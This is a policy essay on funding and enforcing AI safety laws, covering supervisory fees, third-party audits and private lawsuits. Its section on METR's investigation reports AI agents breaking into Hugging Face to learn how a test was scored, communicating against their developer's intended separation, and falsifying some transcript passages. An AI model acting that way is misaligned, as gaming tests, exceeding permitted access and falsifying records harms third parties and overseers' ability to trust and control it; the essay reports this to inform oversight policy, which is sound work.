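Governments also want AI companies' investment. A minister who hopes a developer will build a data centre has a reason to dislike a large fine against that developer, and Kai Zenner made a similar point about national authorities in the EU. This pressure is hard to document because it requires no lobbying.

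### The case for restraint

Critics of strict enforcement argue that it takes engineers away from useful work and helps China. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. That is equivalent to 355 engineers working for a year, which is a real burden but amounts to about half of one per cent of Meta's workforce. ITIF also complains that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines, but that figure is their share of fines imposed, and Ireland has collected almost none of the money.

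ITIF's stronger argument is that legal uncertainty delays products. It cites Microsoft, which postponed an AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how the law applied. But a regulator can reduce that uncertainty by explaining the rules and enforcing them consistently. If it holds back from enforcing them without explaining why, companies remain just as unsure.

Another argument against large AI companies and their regulators comes from the right. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that the companies don't need regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve its industry, because they originated the regulations. Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly fits this view. But a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would gain little from a law that puts most of its duties on the largest developers.

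Restraint can also be a legitimate political choice. Voters elected Trump and the members of the European Parliament who approved the Omnibus, and they are entitled to governments that prefer faster innovation to stricter rules. This argument is strongest when politicians change the law openly, as the EU did, because opponents can see the change and campaign against it. It is weaker when a duty remains law but officials quietly choose not to enforce it. Companies that paid to comply are then at a disadvantage to those that didn't, and the public believes it has a protection that no longer works.

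Demand for enforcement comes from both parties. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI five months before California's Democratic one did. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Senate to set binding federal standards and let states go further. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan notes. Those votes were mostly about local concerns such as electricity and water, but they give politicians of both parties a reason to avoid looking too close to the AI industry.

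## Would a different way of funding regulators close the gap?

The European Commission expects to have the equivalent of 270 full-time staff supervising the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2027, nearly four times as many people as now enforce the AI Act. The Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026) puts the cost of this work at €58.5 million, which the platforms must cover through a fee. The AI Act has no such fee for general-purpose models, so the AI Office had to wait for money from the EU's ordinary budget for its 38 new posts.

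Legislatures fund most agencies through annual appropriations. The main alternatives are charging supervisory fees like the DSA's, letting an agency keep part of the penalties it wins, and paying outside lawyers a share of what they recover.

| Model | Who controls the money | How stable it is | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Legislature | Varies with politics | Avoid angering the politicians who set the budget |
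| Supervisory fee | Legislature or regulator sets the total; companies must pay | Usually high | Depends on what the companies get in return |
| Retained penalties | Agency, up to any legal limit | Low | Pursue cases that bring in money |
| Outside lawyers paid a share | Law firm advances the costs of one case | Ends with the case | Seek large payments quickly |

There is a good democratic reason to fund regulators through appropriations: an agency that can fine companies billions should answer to elected politicians. But the budget those politicians set can have little to do with the agency's workload. Britain's equality regulator has had the same budget since 2012, and a 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 interrupted much of the FTC's work. A company that wants a weaker agency also needs to persuade only the few legislators who write the agency's budget.

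### Living on penalties

If an agency keeps the penalties it collects, one successful case can pay for the next. Since 2004, California has reserved penalties under its Unfair Competition Law for enforcing consumer-protection law, so a win against OpenAI would help fund later cases. Britain's data-protection regulator may keep up to £7.5 million a year of its penalties to cover legal costs.

A regulator funded by its own fines would get the money only after the investigation and any appeals. Ireland's data-protection regulator has collected almost none of its fines, so it could not have covered its costs with them. Relying on fines may also lead a regulator to neglect breaches with small penalties, such as late incident reports, even when they are important for safety.

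American police forces have a similar incentive, because they can often keep part of the property they seize in drug cases. The economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found in 2007 that local governments cut police budgets to offset the seizures, and that police responded to whatever gain was left. A legislature could likewise cut an AI regulator's budget to offset the penalties it keeps, and the regulator would then need those penalties just to maintain its old level of funding.

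### Lawyers who work for a share

An attorney general can hire a private law firm that earns a percentage of what it recovers and nothing if the state loses. The firm pays for lawyers and experts up front, so even a poorly funded office can bring a very large case. Several states sued the tobacco industry this way in the 1990s. Arbitrators awarded the lawyers for Texas, Florida and Mississippi $8.2 billion. Texas also used outside firms in its facial-recognition case against Meta, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

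No other funding model can put so much money behind a case so quickly. But a firm that earns a share of the money recovered has little reason to hold out for an injunction, which might do more for safety. It also won't take cases with small penalties. At a 20% share, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would earn the firm $200,000, far too little to pay for a trial that needs many technical experts. The consumer-protection lawsuits against OpenAI would be much more attractive.

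In 2010, California's Supreme Court allowed local governments to use such firms in the lead-paint case, provided that government lawyers kept control of the litigation. That condition is sensible, but an attorney general with very few staff may find it hard to overrule the firm that prepared the whole case.

### New York's fee

New York will be the first of the three jurisdictions to charge frontier developers for supervision under its AI law. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the Department of Financial Services' direct and indirect costs of administering the act. Payment is a condition of developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The department already has experience charging banks and insurers for its costs.

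The section sets no cap and doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose two developers, with revenues of $400 billion and $1 billion, share a $10 million bill. The smaller one pays $5 million if they split it equally, but about $25,000 if they split it by revenue. The department's new AI office, DIGIT, can write rules to settle this.

The fee may also leave out lawsuits, the most expensive part of enforcement. Developers pay it to cover "administering" the act, which is DIGIT's job and includes reading their incident reports. But the attorney general brings the lawsuits, and the section doesn't mention that office's costs, so New York's taxpayers will probably pay them.

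### The Digital Services Act fee

The EU has charged a supervisory fee under the DSA since 2023. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year and divides the total among the services it has designated as very large. In simplified form, each service's basic fee is:

C × (U × T) / (the sum of U × T for all designated services)

- C is the estimated cost of supervision
- U is a coefficient that rises with the service's average monthly users in the EU
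- T reflects how much of the year the service was on the list

A cap then limits what each provider pays for all its services to 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the other providers make up any shortfall. For example, if a provider's share is €8 million but its net income is €10 billion, it pays €5 million and the others cover the other €3 million.

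The cap means that a company with no profit pays nothing, however much work it creates for the regulator. Bloomberg's *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported that, on preliminary figures, neither Amazon nor X would contribute to the first year's €45.2 million because both had made losses in 2022. Alphabet and Meta would together pay about €31 million. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* describes objections from Meta and from ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Their objections had some merit, since X later received the first DSA fine.

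The same flaw would matter even more for AI, because a developer can lose billions of dollars a year while building some of the world's most powerful models. ChatGPT is now on the DSA list and has to comply with the stricter duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). If OpenAI reports a loss, its competitors Google and Meta will help pay for supervising ChatGPT.

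### The court case over the fee

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees and won in September 2025, though they didn't get their money back. The dispute was over how the Commission had counted users. Platforms calculated their own figures in different ways, and some kept their methods confidential, so the Commission had used data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to all platforms.

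In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use a common method, but ruled that it should have set out the method in a delegated act instead of an annex to each company's fee decision. A delegated act is a type of general regulation that the Commission can adopt only after consulting national experts, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it.

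The judges left the fees in force while the Commission corrects the mistake, which it must do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. They had found no error in the duty to pay, and immediate refunds could have deprived the Commission of the money it needed to supervise the platforms.

That period has not begun, because the Commission is appealing in both Meta's and TikTok's cases. It filed the Meta appeal on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists 11 pending cases about the fees, including challenges by Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. Brandstätter (2026) explains in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that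 the disputes were still creating uncertainty in August 2026 for smaller platforms near the DSA's threshold of 45 million users.

Yet every provider paid its 2025 fee on time, €54.8 million in total. A fee can therefore fund a regulator even while companies challenge the fee in court, at least if judges leave it in force. DIGIT could avoid a similar dispute by putting its formula into a proper regulation before sending the first bills.

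### Nuclear plants and banks

Since the early 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been funded mainly by fees from the companies it regulates. By law, these fees must cover most of its budget, which was about $944 million in both fiscal 2024 and 2025. Owners pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and companies pay about $300 an hour for the commission's work on their applications.

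Congress still decides how much the nuclear regulator may spend. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the agency's budget, threatened to cut that budget by a third because he thought the agency was too hostile to the industry. The threat was serious even though the industry was paying the fees. A fee like this relieves taxpayers but doesn't give the agency much protection from politics.

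Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has more freedom because it sets its own budget after consulting the firms it regulates. It planned to raise about £784 million from them for 2025/26. Its employees are not civil servants, so it can also set their pay, a power that would help an AI regulator more than a larger budget alone. It keeps only enough of the penalties it wins to cover its enforcement costs and passes the rest to the Treasury. It still faces political pressure, and in 2023 Parliament gave it a secondary duty to support the industry's growth and international competitiveness.

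### Do fees lead to capture?

People who worry that fees turn companies into an agency's customers usually point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug companies have paid it to review their products. A typical new application now costs more than $4 million, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. In return, the FDA agrees to performance targets, such as deciding 90% of standard applications within ten months. The agency negotiates these targets with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

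Reviews became much faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues concluded in 2005 that the fee law sped up approvals beyond the existing trend, and found no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But withdrawals are rare, so a study that counts only withdrawals could easily miss a moderate decline in safety.

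Other researchers found signs of such a decline. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues showed in 2012 that the FDA's approvals bunched just before its deadlines, and that drugs approved then went on to have more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this result. Mary Olson found in 2008 that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious side effects.

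Defenders of the fees reply that the FDA had been badly short of reviewers and that patients had died waiting for useful drugs. Carpenter supports part of this defence. In 2003, he and other colleagues found that reviews became faster because the FDA had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or appropriations paid for the staff. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs.

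Taken together, the studies give more reason to worry about deadlines than about who pays the reviewers. Deadlines and fees are hard to separate at the FDA because companies agreed to the fees to get faster decisions. Until 2002, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

AI developers can't make a similar bargain, because none of the three AI laws requires approval before a model is released. That removes the pressure for hasty approvals, but it also removes the industry's reason to want a well-staffed regulator. Unlike a drug company, which loses money when the FDA has too few reviewers, an AI developer may benefit if DIGIT has too few investigators. It is therefore more likely to lobby for a small fee than for a quick decision.

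### What $50 million would buy

If companies with a combined revenue of $500 billion shared the cost of a $50 million AI office in proportion to their revenue, each would pay 0.01% of its revenue. A company with $100 billion in revenue would pay $10 million, and one just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws would pay about $50,000. Any of them would find it difficult to argue that this fee held back innovation.

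The Commission's DSA team had the equivalent of 138 full-time staff in 2025 for about the same money, €42.6 million. Staff accounted for about half of the spending, and most of the rest went on computer systems, contractors and technical support. An AI office would probably want fewer people and higher salaries. If an engineer cost $500,000 a year and everyone else $200,000 (invented figures), it could employ 40 engineers and 60 lawyers and investigators for $32 million, leaving $18 million for computing power, outside experts and litigation.

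Such an office could read every safety framework closely, run demanding tests on several models a year and pay for its own expert witnesses. It would have about as many engineers as the AI Office's safety unit has staff.

Recruiting staff might take years, though. The platforms paid €58.2 million in 2024 for the following year's supervision (Euronews, 2025), but the Commission could not spend €15.7 million of it. About half of the surplus was staff money left over because 80 recruits arrived later than planned. The AI Office would probably have at least as much difficulty recruiting, because it competes with AI companies for engineers. A fee would help the office only if the EU also let it pay more and hire faster.

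More funding would do even less to speed up the courts. An office that spent its full $50 million every year on a case as long as the one over Google's search business would have spent $300 million by now and would still be waiting for the appeal. A larger budget also wouldn't raise California's $1 million maximum penalty or make an employee more willing to report a skipped test.

### Guarding against dependence on the payers

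Funding regulators through fees is most dangerous when companies can choose their regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, which could switch to a different federal or state regulator. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's income. A Senate investigation later found that the office had failed to act on serious problems its examiners had identified before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress then abolished the office.

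A frontier developer can't escape New York's fee so easily, because it would have to stop operating in the state. But if Congress let developers choose between state and federal supervision, regulators might start competing for them by being lenient.

Dependence is also less likely if the payers have no say over the agency's priorities. They can reasonably comment on the fee formula and check the accounts, and the Commission publishes both its estimates and its actual spending. But the payers shouldn't negotiate performance targets, as drug companies do, or pay less when the agency closes an investigation. The formula should use revenue or computing power instead of profit, so a loss-making developer still contributes.

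The law should also allow the agency to build a reserve for litigation. The Commission has to subtract any surplus DSA fees from what it charges platforms in a later year, so it plans to charge only €42.9 million for 2027, although it expects to spend €58.5 million. This is fair to the platforms, but an agency that may face a six-year court case needs money it can keep beyond one budget. New York could let DIGIT save unspent fees up to a fixed limit and let the attorney general use them to sue.

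The AI Office would need new legislation to charge model developers fees, and the Commission has not been eager to extend the DSA's approach. It had no plans for a fee under the Digital Markets Act, its other main platform law, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

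## Can third-party auditors do the checking that agencies cannot?

An agency that can't hire enough engineers may be able to use engineers employed by someone else. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the company nor the regulator checks the company's compliance. Private auditors aren't bound by the EU's pay scales and can hire people of any nationality, which avoids two of the AI Office's main recruitment problems. But a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please it.

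### What an auditor can check

| Question | What the auditor needs | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Access to several versions of the model, and time to test them | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; models the company uses internally |
| Do the safeguards work? | The ability to switch filters on and off, and the settings of the real product | Changes the company makes after the audit |
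| Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Test records, release decisions and interviews with staff | Records the company withholds or never made |

An auditor could test a model for months without learning that the company had skipped a test it promised to run. To find that out, the auditor has to read internal records and talk to employees, and companies have rarely allowed this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Few of them looked at how a company made its safety decisions.

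An audit's value to an agency also depends on who sees the results. An audit that only the company sees may improve its safety practices, but the agency learns nothing from it. A published summary is more useful, though the company may have removed the parts most relevant to enforcement.

Some audits inform a regulator, which still decides whether the company broke the law. Others in effect replace the regulator, because the agency stops checking certified companies or a court has to treat the certificate as proof of care. A careless audit does much more damage when it replaces the regulator, because nobody else checks the company.

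### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But each plant chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. For most plants, that was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

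Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors, and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor chosen at random.
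- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a step the researchers call a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to make such false reports, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

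The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest reduction relative to how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The regulator could fine or close a plant, and it punished violations surprisingly often when it had evidence of them.

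The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. The results also may not fully apply to AI, because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company assessed a risk adequately, while engineers who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same number. Back-checks would work best on the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether a test took place and what score the model got.

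### Boeing and Enron

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The FAA's acting head then told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification itself.

In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Brundage and colleagues treat the disasters as a warning against relying too much on self-certification and deference, and against letting commercial pressure override safety. An independent auditor would have felt less commercial pressure than a Boeing employee, but would still have depended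 on Boeing to describe the software honestly.

Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in 2001, had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, and approved the accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other work auditors can do for the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private non-profit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also inspects a selection of their audits, a bit like the back-checks in Gujarat.

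But American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in almost half of the audits they reviewed. The problem is smaller than that suggests, because the inspectors pick many of the riskier audits and weak evidence doesn't mean that the accounts are false. But AI auditing lacks the long history and detailed standards of financial auditing.

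### Four levels of AI audit

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and more than 40 co-authors propose that private auditors examine frontier developers under public supervision. They want governments to approve the standards, and they want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, to discipline bad auditors.

The proposal covers whole companies, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the developer. The Hugging Face attack later showed why this matters, since an audit of OpenAI's released products would have missed the unreleased model involved. The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

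| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of a model and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; internal records, deeper access to systems, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
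| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, fairly soon, for the leading companies. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so it would probably miss a skipped test. A level 2 auditor would have a reasonable chance of noticing one, because it repeats some of the company's tests and checks its release decisions against the records.

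They expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, but were unsure when the higher levels would become possible. Their cost estimates are also very uncertain, but audits look cheap even if the true figures are several times higher. At $1 million each, yearly audits of ten developers would cost $10 million, a fifth of the $50 million budget imagined earlier for an AI office.

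Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from a law that required audits. This is a reason to treat the recommendations with some caution, although the paper states openly how little the cheaper audits can detect.

### What the law requires so far

The EU's AI Act does not require independent audits of general-purpose models, but companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models and to give the AI Office any resulting reports. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The evaluators test the model but don't check whether the company followed its own framework.

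From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have a yearly independent audit of its compliance with the state's AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and explain any deviations. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires such audits.

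Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a developer fails to have its first audit and up to $3 million for each later violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Since a level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more, a developer that didn't care about its reputation would lose little by skipping its first audit.

The law's safeguards for auditor independence look weak next to the Gujarat experiment. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the developer. Gujarat's old system also had sensible rules, but they failed.

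The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which is a fair way to protect trade secrets. Sending the attorney general a redacted report is harder to justify, because the part the company removed could contain evidence of a breach.

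An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers and given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under a milder version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise.

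Offering a liability shield made some sense, because certification was voluntary and the state needed to give developers a reason to seek it. But a shield is worth the same whichever certifier grants it, so the least demanding certifier is the most attractive. People injured by a carelessly certified model would have borne the loss.

Lawmakers removed the shield before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for official "independent verification organizations", which may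 charge the companies they assess market rates.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may do audits needed to comply with state law. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register or refer them to the attorney general, according to CalMatters. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

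### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR to investigate their behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the published report.

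METR had much better access than most outside evaluators get. It read more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when METR raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data.

The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had explained that the agents were looking for answers to a test. METR added to this explanation, concluding that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

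METR could not establish everything that happened. Some of the agents' messages were missing from the data, and there was so much material that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that OpenAI's agents had falsified, though only on a small scale.

The scope OpenAI chose was a bigger limitation for enforcement. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether it had broken any law or followed its safety framework, but it still cited the report in its defence when California sued.

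METR also says its staff knew, while drafting and editing, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to them, except where the report notes it. But METR felt this pressure even though it is a non-profit and had refused a fee, so paying auditors from a central fund would not remove it, and auditors need a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

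METR wants deeper investigations that would trace an agent's behaviour back to its training and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, already has the independence such work needs. It can subpoena evidence and publishes its own conclusions, but it cannot impose penalties.

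### When audits help a weak agency

Auditing AI developers may not take many people. If each yearly audit took five people four months (an invented figure), ten developers would need about 17 full-time auditors. METR alone has 30 staff. The harder problem is finding people who understand frontier models and will stay independent of the companies that build them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment to make SB 53 work. By the time the report came out in November, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the state office that receives SB 53 incident reports, which suggests how small this field is. A ban on job negotiations during an audit helps, but auditors may also need a waiting period before joining a company they have examined.

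An auditor also has no power to punish. In finance, an auditor's refusal to approve a listed company's accounts is a serious threat because the company has to file audited accounts. Illinois requires developers to have an audit but not to pass it, so a bad report will change little unless the attorney general acts on it or customers object. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators", which would help a weak agency.

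Audits would help such an agency most if they were arranged much as they were in Gujarat. The agency would assign each developer an auditor from an approved list and pay for the audit with a fee on the industry. The law would guarantee the auditor access to internal records, and the agency would receive the full report, including the parts too sensitive to publish.

The agency's own engineers would then repeat some of the auditors' work. With ten developers audited yearly, rechecking one audit in five would mean only two rechecks a year, but each developer would go five years between them on average. Repeating a few tests from every audit would be better, and the AI Office's safety unit of 38 people could probably manage it.

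The agency also has to be willing to punish the violations that auditors find. Gujarat's plants had reason to care about honest reports because the regulator could fine or close them. The agency needs some experts of its own, too, to tell a good audit from a bad one. New York City's consumer department overlooked most of the potential problems in employers' bias audits, which were far simpler than an audit of a frontier developer would be.

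## Can private lawsuits do what regulators cannot?

Few people would sue a trillion-dollar company over a loss of $50, but American law can make such a case worth bringing. In a class action, one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Some laws also set statutory damages, a fixed sum for each breach, so plaintiffs don't have to prove what they lost. Many lawyers work for a share of the winnings, like the outside firms that some states hire. If a company owes a million people $1,000 each, the case is worth up to $1 billion, and a law firm can afford to spend tens of millions of dollars on it without any agency having to fund the case.

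People can sue to enforce a law only if it gives them a private right of action, and the new state AI laws mostly don't. California's SB 53 lets private parties sue only over retaliation against employees covered by its whistleblower rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act doesn't let the public sue over a breach either.

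Private plaintiffs in California may be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly. Like the attorney general, they can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a breach of another statute, provided they have lost money or property. In 2013, the state's Supreme Court let Bank of America customers bring such a claim even though Congress had abolished the right to sue under the statute they relied on. A paying customer of an AI developer could try to bring one based on SB 53. But because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, a judge might conclude that lawmakers wanted no private enforcement.

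### Illinois and Texas

Comparing two American states, Illinois and Texas, comes close to an experiment on private enforcement. Both require companies to get people's consent before capturing biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans, but Illinois lets individuals sue, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2008 | 2009 |
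| Sum per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 |
| Number of cases | Well over a thousand | Two major ones by 2025, against Meta and Google |
| Case against Facebook (Meta) | Filed 2015, settlement approved 2021 | Filed 2022, settled 2024 |
| Amount | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Who was paid | About $400 to each user who claimed; $97.5 million to the lawyers | The state |

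Both cases concerned a Facebook feature that recognised people's faces in photographs. In the Illinois case, Facebook argued that nobody had suffered any real harm, and lost that argument on appeal in 2019. It then offered $550 million, and added $100 million after the judge thought this was too little.

Texas got more than twice as much money as Illinois but less per resident, about $45 compared with $51. The Texas attorney general finished his case in less than half the time the Illinois lawsuit took. But he sued 13 years after the Texas law took effect, and three months after Facebook shut the feature down and promised to delete more than a billion face templates. Facebook didn't credit the Illinois lawsuit for that decision, though it mentioned regulatory uncertainty. If Illinois had also relied on its attorney general, the feature might have lasted longer.

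Private lawyers also sued companies that attorneys general were unlikely to pursue. Many of the Illinois defendants were ordinary employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint. The complaint about rewarding lawyers for trivial breaches is most convincing in these cases, because a worker who presses a finger to a scanner every morning knows that it reads fingerprints, even without a consent form.

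In 2023, Illinois's Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, which made the possible damages absurdly large. The burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. In August 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery per company for the same kind of scan, which would cap the same claims at $47.5 million. The change fixed the worst of the problem while still letting people sue.

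Illinois plaintiffs also obtained settlements from Clearview AI, the facial-recognition company that has apparently paid none of its European fines. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union bars Clearview from selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment in a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the victims a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

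A private right to sue like Illinois's would fit some AI duties badly. When a developer skips a safety test, nobody in particular is wronged, whereas each person whose face Facebook scanned had a claim. Lawyers would also choose the breaches that are easiest to prove, so developers could expect many suits over late reports and missing pages and few over the quality of their risk assessments.

### When liability works better than regulation

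The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability here means making a company pay for harm after it happens, while regulation sets rules in advance. Shavell's comparison rests on four factors:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risks better than the authorities do, liability is better, because a company that expects to pay for harm can choose the right precautions itself.
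- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed everything a company owns, regulation is better.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't tell who harmed them, regulation is better.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts only deal with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

Liability is fairly well suited to cases where a chatbot harms its users, because the developer knows far more about the product than any agency does, the user's family has the chat logs, and a large company can pay. An AI-assisted biological attack is a good case for regulation, since the damage could far exceed what any company could pay and investigators might never learn which model the attackers used.

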